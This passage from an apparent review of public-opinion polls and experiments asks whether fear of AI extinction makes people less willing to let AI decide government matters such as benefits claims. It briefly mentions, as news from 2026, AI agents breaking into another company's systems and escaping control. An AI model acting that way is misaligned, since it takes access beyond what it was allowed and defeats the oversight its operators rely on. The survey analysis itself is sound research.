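| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 US adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry about this; even more worry that people will use AI to harm others |
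| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 US adults | Whether slowing down AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September; US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| AP-NORC | Reported 8 October; US adults | Importance of the US government ensuring that AI stays under human control | Extremely or very important, about 80% |
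| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October; US adults | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk 33% |

Supporters of both parties share the fear, though it is more common among Democrats. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Donald Trump's voters, even though Trump was publicly dismissing the idea. The gap is wider on the stricter ABC question, where 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

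### One country, several answers

In polls taken in the same country within about six weeks, the share of people who fear extinction ranges from 33% to 73%. Much of the difference comes from how pollsters and journalists add up the answers. Quinnipiac's 73% combines people who were very concerned with those who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63% falls to 37% without those who called the risk moderate.

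Registered voters gave a similar answer in a poll by the magazine The Argument. Of the 3,008 polled between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The strongest answers in these four polls range from 27% to 38%, despite the different scales. My rough reading is that about a third of Americans strongly fear extinction from AI, and about another third have a milder fear that shows up only when the question or the headline allows for it.

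Even people who strongly fear AI may not be preoccupied with it. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, so nearly everyone who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. Jain's title suggests that they don't care. They may also think that voting can't reduce the risk, since most British respondents in Cave and colleagues' survey felt unable to influence how AI develops.

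A word like "concerned" also combines beliefs about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about each belief separately, for 18 possible disasters ranging from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups rated the existential risks as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging if they happened. So a person can be somewhat concerned about human survival because she thinks AI will probably threaten it, or because she thinks the chance is small but would rather not take it. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, wording that makes it easy for people with the second view to be counted in the 73%.

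Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that voters connected some of these fears more than experts did. Voters who thought a catastrophe likely also tended to think an AI-induced financial meltdown likely, whereas experts treated the two more independently. This is a small sign that fears of AI spread from one subject to another in the public mind. It concerns beliefs about disasters, though, and a financial meltdown is some way from a benefits claim. (The experts may also have been unusual, because the researchers emailed 8,000 of them to recruit 120.)

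### People or machines

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS found the same order. High concern about human survival therefore doesn't mean that people mainly fear a machine takeover. Someone who imagines a terrorist using AI to design a virus can also correctly say that AI could threaten human survival.

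The two fears give people different reasons to worry about delegating decisions to AI. If the benefits claimant fears a takeover, she might worry that the benefits system will act in ways nobody intended. If she mainly fears misuse, she has more reason to worry that the ministers and officials who control the system might use it to cut payments, and a system that follows its instructions perfectly would not reassure her. Campaigners who talk about superintelligence are mostly addressing the fear of a takeover, which was the minority view in Quinnipiac's poll.

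Extinction also ranks low when pollsters ask about it alongside other dangers. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear and 54% that inequality would grow, compared with 33% who saw a high risk of extinction. These rankings measure perceived risk, not dread, so they are consistent with Gruetzemacher and colleagues' finding that people consider existential risks less likely but worse.

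On ABC's list, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This describes dependence rather than loss of control, because people gradually forget how to manage without a tool that still does what they want. It comes fairly close to algocracy if, for example, staff at a benefits office can no longer assess a claim by themselves.

Many Americans also fear AI's effect on politics. Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears included questions on AI for the first time in April 2026. Of 1,221 adults, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, according to Gazzetta's Greek report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. This was the third most common fear in the survey. Corrupt government officials came first, at 61.1%, so people who want to keep AI out of government may not trust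 the humans who would do the work instead.

### Choices that change the answer

Pollsters can make the public seem more hostile to AI by leaving out a middle answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 42% of 1,330 American citizens surveyed expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, 17% expected a positive effect, and 32% chose "equally positive and negative". Quinnipiac, polling in the same month, asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 55% said it would. The questions differ in other ways, but many of the people who chose Annenberg's middle answer would presumably have had to pick a side in Quinnipiac's poll.

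Answers about the speed of development also depend on the options a poll offers. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between two positions, that AI is good enough and companies should pause, or that they should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Pausing was the choice of 48%, and continuing of 31%. When Quinnipiac offered four positions, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over full speed may want something in between. CBS likewise found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, since most thought the country needed it to compete with China.

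Naming a trade-off seems to matter less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of the same respondents put safety ahead of leading in AI innovation, while 14% put leading first. When Reuters/Ipsos set safety against staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% favored safety and 23% favored staying ahead. Americans clearly want caution from the companies that build advanced AI, but none of these questions covered whether they want a slower rollout of claims-processing software.

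### Beyond the United States

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises a survey in which Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in the spring of 2025. On average, 52% said products and services that use AI made them nervous. This is weak evidence about fear of extinction, because people were thinking about products they might use rather than systems that nobody has built yet, and they could have been nervous about anything from killer robots to leaked passwords.

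The survey is still relevant to the affect heuristic, the theory that things seem less useful to people when they seem more dangerous. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness rose by two or three percentage points, but the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 55% to 59%. These changes across whole populations do not refute the theory, which is about individuals, because the people who became nervous may not be the ones who became convinced of AI's benefits.

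Respondents in North America and Europe were generally more nervous and less excited about AI than those elsewhere. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. For government decisions, the figures on trust matter more. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. An American who objects to AI in a benefits office may be objecting to the government as much as to the AI, so a Singaporean with the same fear of extinction may not react in the same way.

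### Before and after an alarming summer

News about AI became much more frightening between July and September 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and the heads of leading AI laboratories called for a slowdown. If existential-risk framing makes people think worse of AI in general, answers to repeated poll questions should have become more negative over those months.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March and found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac later asked the same question again, and by the end of September the figure was 53%. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share calling AI's effect on society negative rose slightly, from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos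 began asking in March.

Neither change is large enough to mean much. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if the September poll was about as precise, chance could easily produce a difference of four or five points between them. For Reuters/Ipsos, chance could produce a difference of about four points. The results are compatible with no change, or with a modest rise in hostility that either poll happened to miss.

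The bigger change came in the year before the alarming summer, when the share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55%. The campaign to prohibit superintelligence fell within that year, but the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose over the same period, from 56% to 70%. CBS found in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, whereas opinions did not closely follow age or party. If one fear does shape people's view of AI as a whole, fear of job loss is at least as plausible a candidate as fear of extinction.

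Opinion of AI in daily life hardly changed from March to September, even though a great deal of frightening news reached the public. This seems to count against strong spillover, but it could be misleading in several ways.

Fear of extinction may not have increased. Quinnipiac reported concern about human survival in September but gave no equivalent figure for March, so we can't tell whether the news changed it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters already considered extinction likely in early June, and news that repeats what people believe can do little to change their views. Some people also discounted the warnings. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, but 26% thought they were marketing their products. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

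Other influences could also have hidden an effect. For example, people were using AI more. By March 2026, 51% had used it for research, up from 37% a year earlier, and people who find it helpful every day might be less affected by pessimistic news about it. Pollsters also interviewed different people each time and could not compare them with a group who had heard no news. And a person can become less willing to let AI decide her benefits claim without changing her mind about whether it does more good than harm in her life. The comparison makes a large, general collapse in attitudes to AI unlikely, but it can't rule out a small effect or one limited to government decisions.

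### Polls that support a campaign

Organisations that want stricter rules for AI also commission polls. The AI Policy Institute, which describes its research as independent, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and used the results to argue for regulation in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute recruited respondents from online panels that people join by choice. It also released the full wording of its questions, which makes its methods easier to judge than those of many news polls.

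Most of the policy questions asked respondents to choose between two positions or say they weren't sure, and the answers depended heavily on which positions were paired. One option was to ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which resembles the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute has campaigned for. Sixty-three percent of voters chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

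Campaigners on either side of a ban could truthfully quote the survey, with supporters citing the 63% and opponents the 21%. The AI Policy Institute interprets the higher figure as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a demand for prohibition, which seems right. But the wording also favoured the institute's preferred option, mandatory standards. The description of that option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative made users responsible for any illegal activity. Few people would choose an option that doesn't mention stopping bioweapons over one that does. In the same survey, support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, once the alternative included guardrails.

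The institute asked about loss of control differently, by giving voters statements to accept or reject. There was overwhelming agreement:

- 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems.
- 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it.
- 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

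People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when nobody presents the other side, so these percentages are probably too high. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so a voter who doubts that the risk is serious but wants Congress to monitor it cannot answer accurately. Still, the news polls point in the same direction, and a more balanced question would very likely have produced a majority too.

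I would be more careful with the survey's findings about age. The institute found that the share of people more concerned than excited rose with age, from 41% among those aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. But AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, and ABC found that people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society. One possible explanation is that younger people are both more worried and more excited, so a question that compares the two makes them look less worried than they are.

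### What "human control" leaves out

The most consistent result in all these polls is that Americans want people to stay in control of AI. We can infer little from it about whether someone would accept a particular automated decision, even though it sounds like a rejection of delegation.

The benefits claimant could want the government to keep AI under human control and still be happy for software to approve her claim, as long as officials can inspect it, correct it and switch it off. Her neighbour could give the same answer because he thinks an official should read every form. AP-NORC would count both among the eight in ten. Because so many people give this answer, it also can't explain why they disagree about specific uses.

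An off switch does not necessarily make people feel in control either. Officials can already turn off a benefits system whenever they like, but that does not give a claimant whose application it wrongly refused any more perceived control. None of the poll questions about powerful AI measures perceived control.

Respondents move between these meanings. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He went on to mention *The Terminator*, and then said of AI that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If he told a pollster that human control was extremely important, it would be hard to say whether he was thinking of his job, the extinction depicted in the film or his own powerlessness.

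Answers vary much more when questions concern specific uses of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans opposed letting the military use AI to select targets by 51% to 36% but split almost evenly on its use in surveillance for security purposes (45% in favour and 44% against). They also split almost evenly on health care, where 45% expected AI to do more harm than good and 43% expected the reverse. Four in five would refuse a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedule.

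The age groups in that poll offer a rough test of whether general worry about AI determines support for particular uses. Concern about AI was almost the same in the youngest generation (78% of those born from 1997 to 2008) as among baby boomers (82%), but only 36% of the youngest group supported military surveillance with AI, against 53% of the boomers. The gap fits better with the idea that people judge each use separately than with the idea that they have a single feeling about all AI. However, older people may trust the military more, in which case the difference has little to do with AI. The figures also compare groups rather than individuals, and they cover general concern rather than fear of extinction.

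In its poll, Quinnipiac asked people to assume that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would then rely on the AI alone, while 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both. Even with the usual worry about mistakes removed, most people wanted AI to assist a human rather than read the scans alone. People can hold this preference without believing that AI will take over.

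## Experiments that show people existential-risk messages

Unlike polls, experiments can separate the effect of existential-risk warnings from the effect of other events, because researchers choose who reads the warnings. Few researchers who have run such experiments were interested in delegation. The largest project tested a long-standing criticism of existential-risk framing.

### The distraction hypothesis

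According to the distraction hypothesis, people who hear that AI might end humanity pay less attention to the harms it already causes. In summer 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They called such talk fearmongering and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. They also thought it helped technology companies, because portraying AI as all-powerful attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American* that year.

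If the distraction hypothesis is right, a benefits claimant who reads about superintelligence may stop asking whether the benefits software treats households like hers fairly. She would then be more willing to let it decide her claim, or at least less watchful when it does. This is roughly the opposite of spillover, in which fear of catastrophe makes her more suspicious of the software. Critics of existential-risk framing sometimes warn of both effects, but the same message can't easily have both on the same person.

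In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replied to *Nature* with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests the acceptable risk is at most that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in ten million. Anyone setting aside the existential risk of AI would have to be extremely confident that it is tiny, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that confident.

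Price accepts in principle the objection that any absurd story could deserve attention if the disaster in it were big enough, but points out that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Price's argument gives a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show that people can do so without neglecting bias or job loss. He asks why we shouldn't care about both. Perhaps we should, but it would take an experiment to find out whether readers of alarming headlines do.

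Another version of the complaint is about money. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman systems and to $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Experiments on readers can't test this version, because a government could cut its budget for auditing benefits software to pay for research on superintelligence even if every citizen worried about both. It is unclear how much of the OpenAI and Open Philanthropy money would otherwise have gone to such audits, since private donors worried about extinction might have spent it on something unrelated to AI.

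### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the version about people's attention in three online experiments in 2024, with paid participants recruited through the company Prolific. The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part in more than one experiment.

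Participants in one group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences between the groups would reflect the subject and not the writing.

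In the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. This question seemed to mix likelihood with capability, so participants in the second experiment separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, participants rated AI's capability to cause each outcome, as well as the outcome's likelihood and impact.

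The table shows how the answers of people who had read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
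| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

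The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the effect was less convincing on the longer scale. Ratings rose by 0.25 on the 1-to-5 scale, about 6% of its range, and by 0.31 on the 1-to-10 scale, only about 3% of its range. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, the ratings of those risks should have fallen, but only one of the seven did.

### One result among 69 hypotheses

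The lower impact rating in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, and its credibility depends partly on the adjusted P value. A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a result seriously if its P value is below 0.05.

Someone who runs many tests will get some low P values by luck. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. Even if the headlines had no effect, you would still expect about three or four of the 69 P values to fall below 0.05. Adjusting means raising each P value to allow for this. The simplest method, which is stricter than the others, multiplies each P value by the number of tests, so 0.002 becomes 0.054 in the second experiment, which had 27 hypotheses.

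After adjustment, the result for impact has a P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. I wouldn't dismiss it for that reason, because there is no real difference between 0.049 and 0.051. Adjustment reduces false alarms but makes researchers more likely to miss real effects, which is the more serious mistake when the claim is that existential headlines do *not* distract people.

The third experiment is a better reason for doubt because it asked more participants the same question, and the impact rating rose slightly instead of falling. Based on the published P value, the true effect among these participants was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 is very unlikely.

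Still, the results of the two experiments differ by about half a point, which is more than chance would usually produce. The design may have mattered, since participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. Half the participants in the second were also British. If British readers are more easily distracted, an experiment with only Americans could not have shown this.

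It is also odd that participants gave existential risks such as human extinction about the same impact rating as immediate risks such as misinformation. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, American voters rated existential disasters as much more damaging than the others. Some of Hoes and Gilardi's participants may have read "significant" in the impact question as "worth worrying about". The only sign of distraction comes from this question, which people may not have understood as intended.

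### More worry, or more respect?

The table's rows on AI's capability to cause immediate risks are more relevant to delegation. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing harms such as bias and job loss, which the headlines were not about. This looks like a small spillover from one fear to another. The increase in the third experiment was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment, so the evidence is weak.

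*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the broader conclusion from the study that concerns about AI generally add up and do not compete. The experiments give more support to the claim that concerns do not compete than to the claim that they add up. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

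Even the increase in the first experiment has two possible explanations. The headlines might have given the claimant a bad feeling about everything called AI, which led her to rate it as more capable of causing bias. This is the affect heuristic, and it would make her less willing to let AI decide her claim. Or she might have concluded that AI is powerful and so can do more of anything, including causing bias. This is the competence effect, and it might make her more willing to let AI decide.

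Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI's benefits, which could help distinguish the affect heuristic from the competence effect. Frightening headlines should make the benefits seem smaller if the affect heuristic is at work, but should make AI seem more capable of producing benefits too if the competence effect is. Hoes and Gilardi graph each group's average benefit ratings but don't estimate how much the existential headlines changed them. Their data are public, so someone could calculate this quickly.

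The experiments could not have detected whether existential-risk stories distract people by displacing other news about AI. Participants who read about extinction still knew whatever they had previously heard about biased software. But a newspaper has limited space, and if its editors replace a story about a benefits system with one about Geoffrey Hinton, readers never learn about the benefits system. To test this, researchers would have to control what people read for months, or study what editors leave out.

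### Longer and stronger messages

Five headlines are far less exposure than the public has had since 2014. Even a single sentence was associated with a small but measurable difference in support for AI in a study by Bingaman and colleagues (2021). Some respondents read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. Of these respondents, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such message and 59% of those who read a positive one. The sentence mentions disruption as well as extinction, so it's impossible to tell which of them lowered support.

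Hou and colleagues chose alarming texts for the "Doomsday" packet in their experiment partly because earlier research had found that such texts can change views of AI. In that research, in May 2024, 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, while a control group of 1,330 read only a short definition. Those who read the article supported further AI development less than the control group did, by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Their faith in science to solve problems was also 0.22 points lower, and they were more inclined to want scientists to understand the possible problems before releasing more AI.

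The fall in faith in science is a real case of spillover, because people who had read bad news about one technology thought worse of science in general. But the article was mostly about ordinary harms, such as mistakes, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. This makes it harder to blame extinction stories for any loss of support for AI, since a text about immediate risks can cause a large one. It also means that an experiment on existential-risk framing needs a comparison group that reads about other dangers. (The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, so the result applies to fairly attentive readers.)

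The Doomsday packet, which people read between January and May 2026, was even longer. There is very strong evidence that they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively after reading it. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. The same ratio for confidence in safety testing was 37.

People's other opinions hardly changed. The researchers described incidents in which AI had caused harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and asked people to rank how responsible the user, the company that made or ran the system, and the AI itself were. After reading about catastrophe, people ranked the user and the company much as they had before. A claimant at the benefits office who had started to think of AI as an independent force might stop blaming the ministry for a wrong decision, but the packet did not seem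 to have this effect.

Hou and colleagues found a hint of an effect in people's language. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and the Doomsday readers used more human terms for the chatbot the second time. The researchers call the evidence strong, but the data were only 2.7 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none, and elsewhere in the paper they describe a slightly higher figure as weak.

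### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied an audience that heard the strongest message in any of these experiments. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He summarised his case in 13 minutes, spent another 35 answering a moderator's questions and counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience.

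About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. Their average estimate rose by only six points, from about 51% to 57%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median jumped when a few people near the middle moved up one range. Most respondents (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

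People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These groups are tiny, but the pattern makes sense because people who already know the arguments have less reason to change their minds when they hear them again. It also suggests that experiments in 2026 may underestimate how much these messages affected the public when they were new. But people who know little about AI may also be the quickest to change their minds back.

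The survey has obvious weaknesses. Soares co-wrote the paper and gave the talk whose effect it measures. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to an hour of argument may feel they ought to have been persuaded, even when they answer anonymously. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who responded to the same statement in a 2023 poll.

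### The least popular message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written by staff of advocacy and campaign organisations, tested 18 of their campaign messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The staff wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, fifteen times over, and chose the most and least compelling of each four.

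On average, messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential-risk messages came fourth out of six, although the paper's summary puts them last across all demographics.

A forced choice like this ranks the messages against one another, but it can't show whether respondents found all 18 moving or none of them. The campaigners also didn't check whether anyone signed a petition afterwards. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsily worded message could lower the average for the whole theme, as happened with mental health.

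The campaigners offer several explanations for why warnings of extinction fail to move people. The more plausible ones are that people struggle to imagine very rapid growth in AI's abilities and that a takeover by machines is unlike anything in their own lives. Another is terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by playing them down or avoiding them. If that defence were very strong, existential headlines would leave belief in the danger unchanged or even reduce it. Hoes and Gilardi found that the headlines increased it, so people do seem to take the message in.

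The second of these could limit spillover. If a claimant can't connect superintelligence with anything that has happened to her, she may not think of it when an official asks whether software can check her payslips. But she might make the connection because the benefits system is the only AI she has to deal with.

### Taking the takeover away

Researchers can also show people a message that makes an AI takeover seem less likely. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest to doing this. The institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems, wanted people to think about bias and regulation instead of conscious machines.

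The FrameWorks Institute's simplest message defined AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. A longer version added that AI has no human-like awareness or consciousness. In interviews and group discussions, some participants first argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The institute reported that they seemed reassured after reading the longer version and began to talk about AI as something people can control.

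The institute warns that people who learn that AI is only a program working on data may conclude that it is objective and makes no mistakes, because it lacks human weaknesses. The claimant could then lose her fear of machines taking over and, for the same reason, trust the benefits software too much. If this happens often, less talk of existential risk could make people more willing to delegate decisions, but for a bad reason. The institute presents this only as a possibility. In two surveys, it asked people who had read the longer version whether AI's results are always accurate and unbiased, but it does not report their answers separately.

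To counter it, the researchers recommend explaining how people are involved in AI and how data can carry society's biases. In one of the survey experiments, two such explanations reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6% compared with a control group. These changes are small, and people answered right after reading the explanations.

The institute's three experiments had large samples, totaling 7,867 American adults. But it tested 32 messages on several sets of questions and, in its account of the methods, mentioned no adjustment for the number of tests. It also treated results with P values of up to 0.10 as part of the wider pattern. Some of its smaller effects might disappear under the standards that Hoes and Gilardi applied to their own work. The surveys are also old. They ran from July 2022 to March 2023, and when they began, most Americans had not used a chatbot.

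I have a more basic doubt about the reassuring definition, which calms people by denying that AI is conscious. Bostrom's argument doesn't require AI to be conscious. Readers who relax after learning that AI has no awareness have dropped a misconception from films, but they have learned nothing about whether engineers can control a very capable system with the wrong goal. The definition might reassure fewer people after the agent escapes of July 2026.

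### What the researchers didn't ask

None of these experiments measured whether an existential-risk message changes support for letting AI make a government decision, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Their questions were mostly about what companies and governments should do about AI. The FrameWorks Institute asked about audits, fines and limits on data. The Harvard audience considered global priorities, and the people surveyed by the campaigners chose between messages meant to make them act.

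Answers to such questions are a poor guide to whether people would accept decisions made by AI. A benefits claimant who wants strict rules for AI companies may distrust software that decides claims, or she may accept it because she expects the rules to make it safe. The questions about AI doctors and teachers in the experiment by Hou and colleagues are more relevant, but a person can reject an AI teacher because she values human company, which few people look for in a benefits office.

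The most promising evidence comes from questions Hoes and Gilardi already asked in their second experiment, about support for AI policies, the perceived power of AI and feelings toward AI. Their article gives no results for these three measures, concentrating instead on capability, likelihood and impact. The answers about feelings matter most, because spillover is supposed to work by making people feel worse about AI as a whole. If five headlines about extinction left those feelings unchanged among 3,000 people, the headlines probably did little to change participants' views of a benefits system either. If feelings did become worse, researchers would still need to ask about the benefits system.

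Adding that question would take little extra work. With the third experiment's 4,800 participants split evenly into four groups, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a drop in support of about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, assuming answers vary about as much as they usually do on such scales.

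## Surveys that compare fear of AI with support for AI in political decisions

Polls show how many people fear AI and how many would accept particular uses of it, but they rarely connect the two answers. Some academic surveys ask the same people whether they fear AI and whether it should have a role in political decisions, so researchers can check whether those who fear AI are less likely to support such a role. Because researchers did not assign fear at random, a link between the two answers could have several causes.

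### Members of parliament in Britain and Japan

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports online panel surveys of adults in the United Kingdom and Japan from November 2024. Respondents were asked to think about how AI will advance over the next few years and to rate their support for two uses of it in politics, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The uses were assistance ("AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions") and delegation ("AI or robots taking decisions for politicians"). Respondents also rated their agreement with statements such as "AI scares me" on a scale from 1 to 7.

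| Average answer | UK (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for assistance, 1 to 5 | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Support for delegation, 1 to 5 | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| "AI scares me", 1 to 7 | 4.87 | 4.43 |
| AI has many beneficial applications, 1 to 7 | 4.29 | 4.59 |

Support is below the midpoint of 3 in all four cases. Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest possible answer even to AI that only helps members of parliament (MPs). The word "robots" may have reduced support for delegation, because it suggests a physical machine more than a piece of software. The averages leave out about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese sample, who skipped a question or answered "don't know".

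### What one more point of fear goes with

Pickering and colleagues then used regression to compare people who differ in how much AI scares them but are alike in age, sex, education, trust in government and in other people, willingness to take risks, political leaning and two other attitudes to AI. Among Britons, each extra point on "AI scares me" was associated with 0.14 points less support for assistance and 0.08 points less for delegation.

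If two Britons are alike in all those respects, except that one is not scared of AI at all (1) and the other is as scared as the scale allows (7), the frightened one should support assistance less by 6 × 0.14 = 0.84 points and delegation less by 6 × 0.08 = 0.48 points. In Japan the coefficients are 0.07 and 0.08, so the differences are 0.42 and 0.48. Frightened people are less willing to let AI into politics in both countries and for both uses, and none of these four links is likely to be due to chance.

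The same numbers suggest that most of the resistance has causes other than fear. The average Briton scores 4.87 on fear and 1.40 on support for delegation. If fear fell to 1 and the coefficient applied in full, support for delegation would rise by about 0.31 points, to 1.71, and support for assistance would reach about 2.66. The Japanese averages would be about 2.5 for delegation and 2.7 for assistance, so the average person in both countries would still lean towards opposition. This projection is rough, since it treats the link as causal and assumes that every point of fear has the same effect.

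Fear also explains little of why British respondents support delegation less than Japanese respondents do. British respondents are 0.44 points more afraid, but at the rate support falls with fear in Britain, that difference would account for only about 0.04 of the 0.81-point gap in support.

The belief that AI is beneficial also seems to matter. It was more strongly linked than fear was to support for AI assisting MPs (0.23 per point against 0.14 in the UK, and 0.18 against 0.07 in Japan). The two links were about equally strong for delegating decisions to AI. People who think AI is useful are fairly comfortable with MPs using it, but its usefulness matters less to them when AI would replace the MPs.

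### No room left to fall

In Britain, fear of AI is more weakly linked to support for delegating political decisions to AI than to support for AI assistance. This may seem odd, since someone who worries about machines taking over should object most to delegation.

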